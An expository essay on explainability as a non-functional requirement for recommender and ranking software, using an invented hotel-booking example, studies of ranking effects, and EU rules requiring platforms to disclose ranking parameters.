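# Explainability as a requirement for software that influences users' choices

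## Quality requirements and software that ranks options

Requirements engineering is the part of software development in which people work out what a system must do and how well it must do it, and write this down as requirements that others can use to build and check the system. Some requirements describe tasks, such as letting a traveller search a booking site for hotels by date. Others describe qualities, such as speed or security. Since 2019, some requirements engineers have treated explainability as another such quality. Roughly, a system is explainable if the people concerned can get explanations that enable them to understand it.

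Recommender systems are one kind of software that people demand explainability from. They select or order items for a user, as in a news feed, a shop's suggestions or a ranked page of hotels. The user sees the order but usually not the reasons for it.

### Functions and qualities

Engineers can easily say that a functional requirement states something the system must do, but non-functional requirements are harder to define. In *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007), Martin Glinz compared how thirteen sources treated the term and found that two of them, both industry standards, did not define it. The other definitions differed on whether a constraint is a kind of property, whether performance is a quality or a separate category, and whether a non-functional requirement has to apply to the whole system. A workable definition, close to one on Glinz's list, is that a non-functional requirement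 states a quality a system must have or a constraint it must respect.

A popular rule of thumb is that functional requirements describe what a system does and non-functional requirements describe how it does it. Lawrence Chung's lecture slides quote a similar definition from the engineering body IEEE. Glinz thinks the rule is too coarse. If a particle physicist were asked what the data-processing software for a detector must do, one of the first answers would be that it must cope with the volume of data. That is a performance requirement, which is usually classed as non-functional, even though it answers a question about what the system must do.

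Glinz instead classifies a requirement by asking why somebody stated it. If the purpose was to specify behaviour, data or reactions to input, the requirement is functional. If it was to limit time, speed, volume or throughput, it is a performance requirement. If it was to secure a particular quality, such as reliability or usability, it is a quality requirement. Any other restriction on the solution is a constraint. The categories are checked in that order, and the first one that fits applies. Performance requirements, quality requirements and constraints all count as non-functional.

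A requirement's purpose matters as well as its wording, because the same need can be worded in several ways. Glinz gives the example of a company that wants to protect its customer data. It could require that the system prevent all unauthorised access, that an intruder's chance of success stay below one in 100,000, or that the database admit only users who have identified themselves with a name and a password. The third version describes a function, but its purpose is still security.

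The wording matters a good deal for testing, however. Testers can measure a number or test a described operation, but a purely qualitative statement gives them nothing to check directly, so they have to rely on prototypes, users' judgement of the finished system, or a proxy measure. *From Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026), an article for practising systems engineers, criticises academics for continuing to ask what a non-functional requirement is when practitioners want to know how to safeguard a property in a design. It distinguishes three ways of doing so: functionalisation, budgeting and validation of the whole system. Glinz's password version looks like a case of functionalisation.

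### Why qualities are hard to pin down

Chazette and Schneider (2020), in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, list three features that make such requirements difficult. They are subjective, relative and interacting.

Subjectivity means that one person may consider a requirement met while another does not. *The NFR Framework in Action*, a chapter of the book *Non-Functional Requirements in Software Engineering*, works through the example of a credit-card system. Its functions are easy to list: authorise purchases, update accounts, produce statements. But the accounts should also have "good security", which different people may understand differently. The chapter therefore breaks security down into integrity, confidentiality and availability, and integrity into completeness and accuracy. The framework calls such aims softgoals. A developer judges how well the design achieves each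 one, and "good enough" is often the realistic target.

How well a system meets a quality requirement also depends on the person and the situation, which is what Chazette and Schneider mean by "relative". A search page that suits someone who books hotels every week may be hard to use for someone who does so once a year. Working on one quality can also help or hurt another. Security and usability are the textbook example of a conflict, since a security mechanism can make a system more complex and therefore harder to use.

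This causes problems at two points. The first is elicitation, or finding out what people need. Cysneiros notes in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Using Catalogues to Elicit Non-Functional Requirements* that even recognising that a particular quality is needed is a challenge. A traveller consulted about a new booking site will probably ask for a search by date, but may never mention wanting to know why the top hotel is ranked first. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) point out in *Exploring Explainability* that knowledge about qualities is mostly tacit, scattered among people and based on experience. Engineers therefore keep catalogues of qualities and of the conflicts between them.

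Quality requirements can also be hard to test. Performance is the easy case, because everyone agrees to measure it in time, volume, or volume per unit of time. Glinz argues that no other quality has generally agreed measures, so eliciting one always includes getting the people involved to agree on how to measure it. If a booking site's requirement is "The results shall appear within one second", testers need only a stopwatch and some agreement about the test conditions. "The site shall be explainable", like "good security", has to be broken down before anyone can test it.

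### From a catalogue to a ranked list

Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a page from an online course, describes a common design in three steps. First, the system narrows everything on offer to a much smaller set of candidates. On YouTube, this step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Second, another model scores the candidates and picks perhaps ten to show. It can be more precise because it has fewer items to score. Third, the system re-ranks the scored list using further rules, which may remove items the user has explicitly disliked, push up newer material, or make sure that the results are not all alike. A business can add its own rules here too. Displaying the remaining items is a separate step, because the page can show a bare list or add labels and reasons.

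Lodging search works similarly. *Applying Embedding-Based Retrieval to Airbnb Search* (2026) describes a fast first model that filters tens of thousands of homes, a more computationally demanding model that scores each remaining home individually, and a final model that arranges the top results jointly. Each model handles roughly a tenth as many homes as the one before.

In a staged system, a later step can only reorder what an earlier step has kept, so a relevant item dropped at the start cannot come back, as *UniSGR* (2026) notes in its criticism of such designs. A hotel may therefore be missing from the page for a reason unrelated to the score. The explanation for its absence can lie in a different part of the system from the explanation for why one listed hotel ranks above another.

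Some recommenders no longer have separate stages. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test at Yandex Music in which one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the ranking stages behind them, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%. The final ordering is simple. The model gives each track a score for each thing the service wants to predict, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and the track with the highest total goes first. The individual scores are harder to follow because a neural network produces them from the user's listening history.

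Before 2015, Airbnb's engineers wrote the scoring functions by hand, according to *Learning To Rank Diversely At Airbnb* (2022). The company later moved to learned models, and eventually to ordering homes by the probability that the guest will book them. When ranking engineers were shown pairs of listings, they correctly identified the one a guest had booked in 70% of the pairs, compared with 88% for the model. So the people who build a ranking cannot always see for themselves what it responds to.

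Hotel owners have the same difficulty. In *MERIT*, Quan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) worked on the hotel search of Fliggy, a large Chinese travel platform. The system multiplies the predicted chance of a click by the predicted chance of a booking and sorts hotels by the product. Quan and colleagues observe that in existing systems of this kind, owners who improve a hotel cannot tell how the improvement affects its ranking. To give merchants a rule they could understand, they added a component that ensures a better score on an index of merchant quality raises a hotel's ranking score and never lowers it. The index covers such things as refused orders and the quality of photographs.

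Somebody chooses what a system scores for, and that choice shapes what users get. Google's *Scoring*, another page of the same course, warns of scoring functions that favour click-bait or overly long content.

### Three hotels

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. It is constructed: the site, the hotels and the numbers are invented. A traveller searches for a room, and the site finds three hotels with a vacancy. It rates each of them from 0 to 1 on three factors, namely how well the hotel matches the traveller's tastes, how good its value for money is, and how much commission it pays the site. Then it combines the ratings:

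score = 0.5 × match + 0.3 × value + 0.2 × commission

| Hotel | Match with tastes | Value for money | Commission | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 3 |

The sum for hotel A is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.65. For B it is 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.62, and for C it is 0.25 + 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.54. No re-ranking rule applies, so the traveller sees the hotels in the order A, B, C.

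Hotel B scores higher than hotel A on both factors that concern the traveller, which together put it ahead by 0.13. But the commission term adds 0.16 more to A's score than to B's, so A ranks first by 0.03. The page need not show this. A traveller who assumes that the site lists the most suitable hotel first will be wrong, and a short note beside hotel A saying "matches your tastes" would be true but would leave out the effect of the commission.

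Some booking sites do take commission into account when they rank properties. Booking.com's page *How we work*, updated in May 2025, describes its search results as a recommendation system. To appear near the top, a property has to do well on clicks, bookings, and bookings that guests do not cancel, but the commission it pays can also influence its position. A thumbs-up badge marks members of a partner programme who pay a higher commission, and an "Ad" badge marks positions in the results that properties have bought outright. Expedia's *How our sort order works* states more specifically that, on most of the company's sites, what it earns from a booking helps to decide the order among properties with similar offers.

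The real systems are much more complicated than the invented one. Booking.com says that the importance of each factor can change with the property and with how people use the platform, so there is no single set of weights to list. The invented site is useful as an example because it has only three factors and fixed weights, so readers can work out why A comes first and check any explanation against the true reason.

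### How explanation became a requirement

Programs offered explanations long before anyone proposed explainability as a requirement. Researchers studied explanations intensively in knowledge-based or expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored specialist knowledge. Chazette and Schneider recount that these explanations were typically meant to help users learn about the domain. By 1993, J. S. Dhaliwal had written a doctoral thesis on the subject, based on experiments, at the University of British Columbia. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (2021) cites it.

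Research on recommender systems added other aims. Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff, whose work Chazette and Schneider summarise, list seven things an explanation might achieve: transparency, scrutability (the user can tell the system that it is wrong), trust, effectiveness, persuasiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. These aims can support one another or conflict. For example, a note praising hotel A may persuade a traveller to book it without helping them choose well.

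Explainability entered requirements engineering in September 2019, when two papers at the field's main IEEE conference treated it as a non-functional requirement. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) complained that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand explainability, and that nobody had a systematic way of designing it in. They set out to examine how engineers could elicit, specify and verify it, using a hypothetical case of hiring software, and hoped that this would eventually lead to a standard procedure for certifying systems as explainable. In *Do End-Users Want Explanations?*, Chazette, Karras and Schneider (2019) asked whether users want this quality, as requirements engineers should before adding any quality to their list. Chazette and Schneider's 2020 article, which reports a survey of 107 end users, pursues the question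 further.

Researchers still classify explainability as a non-functional requirement and still find it hard to define and specify. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) calls the requirement crucial, but first tries to unify its competing definitions. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) addresses the difficulty of specifying explainability precisely in practice. It focuses on the step at which an engineer who has already found a need for explanation must write it as a requirement that others can build from and test.

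## What it means for a system to be explainable

The requirement "The site shall be explainable" doesn't specify what the site must explain or to whom. Requirements engineers therefore define explainability with variables that each project fills in.

### Two definitions

Köhl and colleagues first define an explanation as information that makes any representative member of a target group understand something (the explanandum) with respect to some aspect of it, when that person processes the information in a given context. They then call a system explainable if some means can produce such an explanation. In 2021, Chazette and colleagues defined a system as explainable with respect to one of its aspects, for a given addressee in a given context, if and only if some explainer enables the addressee to understand that aspect in that context by giving them information.

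The slightly earlier paper *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) gives most of the reasons for these variables. It uses the example of a car navigation system that directs the driver off the motorway and back on at the next opportunity. The driver wonders why. The system had received a message about an accident on the stretch it avoided.

The *system* can be anything from a single model to a machine with hardware in it. The *aspect* narrows what is to be explained, because people rarely want a whole system explained. The driver wants to know about one detour, not how the device finds satellites. Köhl and colleagues distinguish the explanandum (such as the results page) from the aspect (the order of the hotels on it), while later definitions treat them as the same thing.

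The *addressee* matters because the same material can explain something to one person and not to another. An engineer can find the reason for the detour in the navigation system's message log. An average driver cannot, but would understand an accident symbol on the map. Since every large group includes somebody who cannot read maps, Bohlender and Köhl refer to representative members, who have the knowledge and abilities typical of the group.

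Bohlender and Köhl left *context* for later work, though they noted that a person may be able to grasp a complicated matter only with enough time. Both later definitions include context. Chazette and colleagues describe it as the interaction of a person, a system, a task and an environment, and say that time pressure and the stakes shape it.

The *explainer* can be something or someone other than the system. A manual counts, because engineers wrote it to explain what the system can do. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) discusses a physician who explains a diagnostic program's findings to a patient. The paper's definition allows such a mediator, so the program could count as explainable to the patient. But the paper focuses on systems that explain themselves directly. On that narrower reading, the program is explainable if its intended addressees are physicians,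 but not if they are patients.

Finally, Bohlender and Köhl separate *information* from its presentation. The log and the map symbol carry the same information in different forms. Information in their sense cannot be false, so they distinguish a faithful explanation from a made-up story by whether the presentation misrepresents things.

Here are the variables for the invented hotel site, once for a customer and once for an auditor.

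| Variable | Customer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| System | The site's search and ranking software | The same software |
| Aspect | Why hotel A is above hotel B in this search | How commission affects the order of hotels in general |
| Addressee | A traveller with no technical training | An inspector who can read formulas and data |
| Context | Choosing a room on the results page, in a few minutes | A review lasting several days, with access to company records |
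| Explainer | The site, through a note beside hotel A | An engineer at the company |
| Information | Hotel B suits the traveller better and is better value, but hotel A pays more commission | The formula, its weights and the ratings from past searches |
| Understanding | Can tell that A would not be first if commission did not count | Can recompute any score and predict the effect of a change in commission |

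A site can be explainable to a traveller but not to an auditor, or the reverse. If the site shows the note but keeps no record of past ratings, a traveller can understand why A is above B, but an auditor cannot find out how commission affects rankings across thousands of searches. If an engineer briefs the auditor thoroughly but the results page remains a bare list, only the auditor understands the ranking. A site can also explain some things to a person and not others. A traveller who reads the note learns why A is above B, but not why the site rated B's match with their tastes at 0.8.

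So nobody can call the site explainable without specifying what about it is explainable and to whom. Bohlender and Köhl expect that particular fields will eventually settle what has to be explainable to whom, and "explainable" on its own could then refer to a known standard.

Chazette and colleagues reached the 2021 definition through a literature review and a discussion with experts. They reviewed 229 papers published between January 1984 and March 2020, 104 found by hand and 125 by following references and citations, and sorted the competing definitions into categories. They then held a four-hour workshop with six philosophers and psychologists. Each participant wrote down a definition beforehand, so that the findings and the debate would not sway them, and the group compared these definitions with those from the literature until it reached a consensus. A second workshop, with seven software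 engineers, dealt with the study's other product, a catalogue of the qualities that explainability helps or harms. The review gives the choice of variables a broad base, but neither group tested the definition on a real project.

### A goal, two systems and correct information

Other researchers added their own definitions, which use overlapping variables under different names. *In Terms of Explainability*, by Arno Leue, Akhila Bairy and Maike Schwammberger, compares four of these definitions and proposes a merged one. The final version defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably contributes to a representative person's understanding of an explanandum (the thing being explained), in a given context and with a given goal. A system is explainable if it has a means of producing such explanations.

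The goal is the explanation's purpose, such as satisfaction or trust. Stating the goal gives testers something to check besides understanding. Leue and colleagues concede that the goal could also be part of the context, so stating it separately mainly makes it harder to overlook.

They also separate the system that explains from the system it explains. In their example, Bob orders a coffee several times from a machine in a smart home, gets nothing and gives up. Later an app tells him that the order failed because the machine was still running its cleaning routine. The app is the explaining system and the machine is the explained one, and Bob deals with them at different times and in different surroundings. Giving each system its own context makes it possible to specify whether an explanation should come before, during or after the thing it explains. This is useful for the hotel site, where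 a traveller who learns about the commission from the confirmation email learns about it too late to choose differently.

Leue and colleagues present the separation of the systems as a change from all earlier definitions. That seems overstated, since Bohlender and Köhl had already allowed another system or a human expert to do the explaining, and reserved "self-explainable" for a system that explains itself. The new part is the second context. The new wording also awkwardly labels the app the "explainable system", although in ordinary usage, and in the list of requirements later in the same paper, the explainable system is the coffee machine.

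The most consequential addition to the 2021 definition is the requirement that explanations be correct. Leue and colleagues want engineers to be able to deduce an explanation from proven models of the system and its surroundings, because only correct information provides a basis for goals such as trust. The 2021 definition does not mention truth, though arguably it does not need to, since nobody comes to understand a ranking from a false account of it. An explicit condition still makes a team less likely to miss a false explanation, which could easily happen if the team only asked users whether they felt informed.

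The condition may be too strong, however. Taken literally, it means that a true answer from the site's helpdesk is not an explanation until somebody has proved it. Leue and colleagues accept that something can be an explanation without being correct, and that complete correctness is a problem for models of a system's surroundings because such models involve idealisation. They support the change with a case study of two invented traffic scenarios. In one, the driver of an emergency vehicle asks a traffic-management system how to get through a junction that he cannot see properly from a distance. He needs a correct answer, but this shows only that correctness is desirable, and a project could just as well demand it in a separate requirement.

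A correct explanation can still be selective. The note "matches your tastes" beside hotel A, for example, leaves out the commission. An engineer could deduce the note from the formula, since the match rating contributes more to A's score than any other factor. The two older definitions require an explanation to make the addressee understand, or enable them to, which the note does not do. Leue and colleagues require only a contribution to understanding, because people often clear up a question over several exchanges. This is realistic, but it lets partial explanations in more easily. A team can guard against them by wording the explanandum precisely, since the note helps explain why A scores well but not why A ranks above B.

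### Explaining the steps and explaining the output

The aspects that Chazette and colleagues found in the literature include a system's inference steps, the relationship between its inputs and outputs, its parameters and data structures, the criteria behind a decision, the aim of an action, the accuracy of its predictions, and the information it has about its user. Some concern how the system computes, and others concern its output.

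On the hotel site, an engineer could explain the steps by describing the scoring formula and the sorting that follows it. Both are the same in every search, so describing them does not explain to a traveller why A came first in this one. To explain the output, the engineer would say that A's commission outweighed B's better match and better value. That answers the traveller's question, but nobody could use it to work out the next list. Researchers on explainable AI similarly distinguish global explanations, which concern a model as a whole, from local ones, which concern a single case.

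A question about a single action can have two kinds of answer. In *Modeling and Reasoning about Explanation Requirements using Goal Models*, Liaskos, Mylopoulos and colleagues distinguish causes that lie in a system's goals from causes that lie in its design rules. A self-driving car enters the highway because its goal is to be in Pittsburgh by six, and also because its design rules require it to enter the highway before it can drive towards Pittsburgh. On the hotel site, the design rule gives commission a weight of 0.2. The goal behind the rule is presumably to earn more from each booking, and a traveller who learns only the rule may still want to know the goal.

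### Interpretability and transparency

Some writers use "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms and others do not. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, a study based on interviews with 14 machine-learning practitioners from 11 companies, found diverse views of explainability among them.

In *Peeking Outside the Black-Box*, Droste, Deters and colleagues use "interpretability" for how well a person can understand a model and reason about it, and they observe that research on explainable AI rarely looks beyond this. They argue that explainability also covers privacy, the operation of the system and the vocabulary of its field. Their example is software that examines photographs of suspicious skin. A dermatologist wants to know why the program arrived at one diagnosis instead of another. A patient using it at home may have more basic questions, such as how to take a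 usable photograph, what "melanoma" means and where the pictures will be stored. Likewise, a traveller on the hotel site may have questions unrelated to the ranking model, such as what "half board" means or why the site keeps old searches.

A system can be interpretable without being explainable, or the reverse. The hotel site's formula is about as interpretable as a ranking model gets, but if the page shows only a bare list, the site is not explainable to travellers with respect to the order. Another site may explain clearly which data it collects even though nobody can follow its ranking model.

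Transparency is closer to disclosure. Chazette and Schneider treat it as a non-functional requirement in its own right, and Chazette and colleagues see it as a quality that explanations help achieve. If the hotel site published its formula on a help page, it would be fairly transparent about its ranking, even if no traveller understood how the commission affected their list.

### Understanding as the test

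All of these definitions depend on somebody understanding something. Bohlender and Köhl grant that "understanding" is vague too, but consider it much more tangible than "explanation", partly because psychologists have studied it. Chazette and colleagues see a practical advantage in that questionnaires and usability tests for finding out what people understand already exist, so a team can measure whether it has met the requirement.

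Leue and colleagues treat understanding as a matter of abilities, which range from recognising something to being able to design it. The hotel site could test this by asking travellers who have read the note which hotel would come first if commission did not count. Without the commission term, the scores are 0.58 for B, 0.52 for C and 0.45 for A, so B would come first and A would drop to last place. Travellers who answer "A" have not understood the ranking, however satisfied they are with the note.

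A test that judges an explanation by what people do afterwards needs care, because people can do the right thing without understanding why. Bohlender and Köhl give the example of an engineer with a bug to repair. If the engineer can find and repair it after reading an explanation, the explanation probably worked. But an engineer who is handed the finished repair can remove the bug without knowing what caused it.

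A definition based on understanding also means that engineers cannot establish explainability by inspecting the software alone. *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* (2021) argues that a technical analysis can show that a system is in principle able to give insight into its decisions, but that it takes psychological research to find out whether an explanation has the intended effect on people. This is a problem for anyone who certifies a system, because its users may change after the test. If the hotel site passes its test with people who book rooms every month and then attracts many first-time users who do not know that hotels pay commission, it may not be explainable to the new users, even though its code is the same.

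Because the 2019 definition refers to a representative member, one confused traveller does not prove that the site has failed. But somebody has to decide what a representative traveller knows and can do, and that decision may determine whether the site counts as explainable. Bohlender and Köhl discuss a navigation system that gives its explanations only in speech. Whether these count as explanations for drivers depends on whether a representative driver must be able to hear. A company that describes its typical user as well informed makes its own requirement easier to meet. A smaller problem is that the definition, read literally, requires *any* representative member to understand, whereas a test with users produces a proportion, so a team has to decide what proportion is enough.

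A team could define explainability by features of the software alone. A test for explainability would then give the same result whoever used the software, but the software could pass with an explanatory note that nobody understood.

### A quality or a function?

Explainability is usually classified as a non-functional requirement, and *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) presents this as the field's position. In *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, however, Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024) combine the perspectives of the law, end users and machine-learning engineers and conclude that explainability is an essential functional requirement.

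Liaskos and colleagues also treat explanation requirements as functional ones, and their worked example shows how this can help a team identify what the software must do. An organisation uses software to schedule meetings, and a participant wants to know why she is on the list. The analysts record this as an explanation goal and break it down into tasks, one of which is to display the reason. Because the software can only display a reason that it has, they find that it must also let whoever calls the meeting enter a justification for each person. They then specify the form of the questions and answers. When someone asks why Anita is a potential participant, the software checks that she is one, looks up the justification and replies that, according to the person who called the meeting, Anita is the newly elected recording secretary.

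Similarly, the hotel site's operators cannot tell an auditor why hotel A came first in a search last March unless the site stored the ratings at the time. A team that wrote down only "the site shall be explainable" might notice this hidden requirement too late.

Still, explainability itself is a quality goal rather than a function. Chazette and colleagues describe how software engineers translate a quality goal into functions, called operationalisations, that help to achieve it. For instance, if a smart home is supposed to be comfortable, one function might be to dim the lights when its owner is tired. In the same way, showing a note beside hotel A is a function that helps to achieve explainability.

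Two cases on the hotel site support this reply. In one, the note appears every time, as specified, but travellers misread it, so the function works but the quality is missing. In the other, the site has no explanation feature, but travellers can ring a helpdesk that answers their questions quickly and clearly. Under both the 2019 and the 2021 definition, the helpdesk can serve as the explainer, so the site may well be explainable without the feature. If the requirement is that the site explain *itself*, it needs such a feature, but having one is still not enough.

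Glinz's rule classifies a requirement by the reason for stating it, and gives much the same result. "The site shall display a note on commission beside each hotel" is a quality requirement if the team stated it so that travellers would understand the ranking, but a functional requirement if the team only wanted to specify what the page displays.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Liaskos and colleagues call explainability a quality of software systems and consider the 2021 definition consistent with their approach, but they treat the requirements for particular explanations as functional. Groen, Deters and colleagues, who discuss explainability together with privacy, instead suggest that such qualities express "stakeholder needs", which are more general than the requirements for any single product. For example, a traveller who wants to know why one hotel is listed above another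 probably wants to know this on every booking site.

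## Why software that recommends or ranks is asked to explain itself

A traveller may want to know why a booking site lists one hotel above another, but that does not give them a right to an answer. The argument that the site owes them one rests on three claims: the order of a list changes what people choose, the company that sets the order has its own interests, and users cannot tell from the list whether those interests have affected it. Sometimes the company's engineers cannot tell either. People may therefore choose for someone else's reasons while believing the reasons are their own. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and even if they are all true, showing that explanations are the right remedy takes a further argument.

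### Position changes what people choose

A competent site puts the better hotels at the top, so top-ranked hotels can be expected to get more bookings even if position had no effect. Separating the effect of position from the effect of quality requires shuffling the list. Expedia did so for about 30% of the searches in a dataset from November 2012 to June 2013. Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, analysed 51,510 of these shuffled searches, which returned 26 hotels on average.

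Moving a hotel up one place raised its chance of a click by 0.14 percentage points and its chance of a booking by 0.008 points. Moving it 13 places, from the middle of the page to the top, adds 1.82 points to the chance of a click and 0.104 points to the chance of a booking. These gains are about 40% and 38% of the average hotel's chances on such a page, which are 4.39% for a click and 0.27% for a booking. Cheaper hotels gain more from a high position than expensive ones with the same features.

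The data are old, exclude people who viewed the list without clicking on anything, and come from long lists. On the invented booking site, all three hotels fit on one screen, so hotel A may gain much less from being first. In Greminger's model, position matters because scrolling takes effort and travellers stop before they reach the lower hotels. If that is right, a note beside the top hotel cannot undo the whole effect, because a traveller who stops early still won't know about a better hotel in 24th place.

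A recommender that also selects what people see can have lasting effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 4,965 American users of X were randomly assigned to one of two feeds and paid to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. One feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other, X's algorithmic feed, reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts.

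Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more. Their views on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index, and they were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account. Their party allegiance did not detectably change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to.

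The effects are modest, and several of the individual results are only just statistically significant, though the result for the combined index is stronger. The experiment also changed order and selection together, so it cannot separate their effects. Still, two randomised experiments in very different settings found that a ranking changes what people do. Neither found that it makes their choices worse, and whether it does depends on what the ranking is for.

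### Whose interests a ranking serves

In *Recommendation Power* (2026), Franck and Peitz, a lawyer and an economist, compare platforms with an independent adviser who considers only the user's interests. They list fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform to recommend something the adviser would not. The platform may earn more from some transactions than others, sell its own products, accept payment for prominent placement, or want to keep people on the site. The list also includes public welfare and the platform's safety, so a departure from independent advice is not necessarily an abuse.

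It is less clear how much such departures harm users. Greminger used the Expedia data to simulate rankings designed for revenue, for the number of bookings and for travellers' welfare. Each of them improved all three outcomes compared with both the shuffled list and Expedia's own ranking. Attractive hotels gain the most bookings from a high position, so a site can raise its revenue by putting them near the top. The results held whether or not travellers adjusted their beliefs to the new ranking. They suggest that a company can pursue its own revenue without telling users and still leave them better off.

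Compiani and colleagues, whose study Greminger discusses, disagree. They used the same data and found substantial trade-offs between revenue and consumer welfare. Their model assumes that travellers see the whole list at once and decide which hotels to look at more closely. Greminger's assumes that travellers discover hotels as they scroll, which Greminger argues fits the bookings better. The estimated harm therefore depends a good deal on how the model assumes people read a list.

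Greminger's model also treats revenue as a percentage of the price and leaves out positions that hotels buy. The invented site, where hotel A comes first only because of its commission, is a different case that Greminger's results don't rule out. Operators' interests can conflict with users' interests, but that doesn't mean they usually conflict badly. A traveller who sees only the list cannot tell which kind of site they are using.

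### What users and staff cannot see

Franck and Peitz observe that users, and the businesses that sell to them, often cannot tell whether an item is prominent because it is relevant or because somebody paid. Personalisation makes this harder. Readers of a printed brochure all see the same page and can discuss it. Suppose a friend of the traveller searches the invented site for the same dates, and the site gives hotel B a match of 0.9 for the friend instead of 0.8. Hotel B then scores 0.67 and comes first, ahead of hotel A at 0.65. If the two compare their screens, they will probably conclude that the site has matched the hotels to their tastes. They will be partly right, but will have no reason to suspect that commission also affects the order.

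People mostly ask for explanations when something looks odd. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025), in *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, interviewed 30 people who spent at least two hours a day on Facebook. The participants wanted explanations mainly for unfamiliar content, and also wanted to know how the platform used their personal data. They were volunteers, and most had to imagine explanations they had never seen, so the study is better evidence of what puzzles heavy users than of what would help them. It also suggests a problem for the argument, because a traveller may never ask about a first result as plausible as Hotel A, even though an explanation would matter most there.

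Haque and colleagues write that the models behind social media recommendations are opaque even to experts. Airbnb's ranking engineers had a similar problem with their own model, which predicted bookings better than they did. If a company does not know what its ranking responds to, it cannot tell its users. An explainability requirement is useful even before any user reads an explanation, because engineers must first find out why the software ranks or recommends items as it does.

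### Autonomy and hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give an influential version of the moral argument in *Online Manipulation* (2019). They define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Someone who persuades you offers you reasons, and someone who coerces you takes away your acceptable alternatives, but in both cases you know it is happening. A manipulator exploits a weakness in how you decide without your noticing. Susser and colleagues object to this because autonomous people act for reasons they can recognise and endorse as their own, while a manipulated person may pursue ends they did not choose or act for reasons that are not really theirs.

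On this account, the problem is that the traveller assumes hotel A is listed first because it is the most suitable, and the site profits from that mistake. If the page mentions the commission, the traveller may still book hotel A, but they can take the commission into account when deciding.

The argument does not cover every unexplained ranking. An alphabetical list also favours whoever is at the top, but nobody is exploiting the reader. Knowing about an influence also does not always remove it, since a traveller who has read about the commission may still not scroll down. The argument therefore supports explaining factors that users would object to or want to weigh more strongly than it supports explaining everything that affects the order.

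### Would other protections work better?

Even if all of this is true, explanations may not be the remedy. A traveller will read an explanatory note for a few seconds, if at all, and cannot check whether it is true. They might gain more from a button that changes the order, an inspector who examines the site's rankings, or a law that keeps commission out of the score.

The button would work well on the invented site. If the traveller sorts by value for money, the order becomes C, B, A, and commission has no effect on it. The traveller can do this without understanding the formula, but someone who believes the list already puts the most suitable hotel first has no reason to press the button. When the study of X began, 76% of the participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, although the chronological feed was only a tab away. Some of them no doubt preferred the algorithm,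 so this is weak evidence that people overlook controls. The finding that switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect is a bigger problem for controls, since it suggests that a control, like an explanation, may come too late to reverse what a recommender has already done.

Auditors can discover things that no traveller could, such as whether commission regularly raises poor hotels in the ranking or whether the site serves some groups worse than others. But auditors also need someone to explain the system to them, so audits are an alternative to notes for travellers, not to explainability. Audits also can't catch errors about one person. If a traveller once booked a room for a friend and the site wrongly infers from it that the traveller likes nightlife, only the traveller can notice the mistake, and only if the site shows them what it has inferred.

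Limits on design remove the problem itself. If the law barred the site from using commission in the score, the site would have nothing to disclose about it. The EU has some such limits. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The Digital Markets Act, which applies to the most powerful platforms, bans them from favouring their own offers in rankings. Franck and Peitz explain that authorities find it hard to police such conduct after the event because a company adjusts its ranking continuously, so there may be no single act to investigate. A ban on using commission would also have to distinguish it from the many legitimate reasons for ranking one item above another.

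The case for explanations is strongest when users would care about the hidden factor and can act on it immediately, as with commission on a booking page. Explanations do little about harms that appear only across many users, and a company can word them to steer people further. Most writers on regulation treat explanations as compatible with other measures. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023), for instance, calls the EU's disclosure rule for recommender systems "some progress" and discusses it alongside risk assessments, audits and access to data for researchers.

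### Which laws require an explanation

EU law contains several duties to explain, which differ in who must explain what to whom. Some require only a general description of how a system works, which a company can write once, while others give a person the right to an explanation of a particular result.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What | General or single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms that use recommender systems | Their users | The main parameters and the reasons for their relative importance | General |
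| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Online platforms that show adverts | Each person who sees an advert | Who is behind it, who paid, and the main parameters for choosing the recipient | Single advert |
| EU consumer law | Online marketplaces and other sites that let people search different sellers' products | Consumers | The main parameters of the ranking and their relative importance; any paid placement | General, except for paid placement |
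| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 | Platforms that connect businesses with consumers, and search engines | Mainly the businesses they list | The main parameters, and any effect of payment on the ranking | General |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | The person it concerns, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Single result |
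| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses a high-risk AI system | A person whom its decision adversely affects | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | Single result |

#### Recommender systems

Article 27 comes closest to a general duty to explain recommendations. A platform must describe the main parameters of its recommender systems in plain language in its terms and conditions. It must explain there why it suggests certain information, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If users can choose between several ways of ordering the items, they must be able to switch directly where the list appears.
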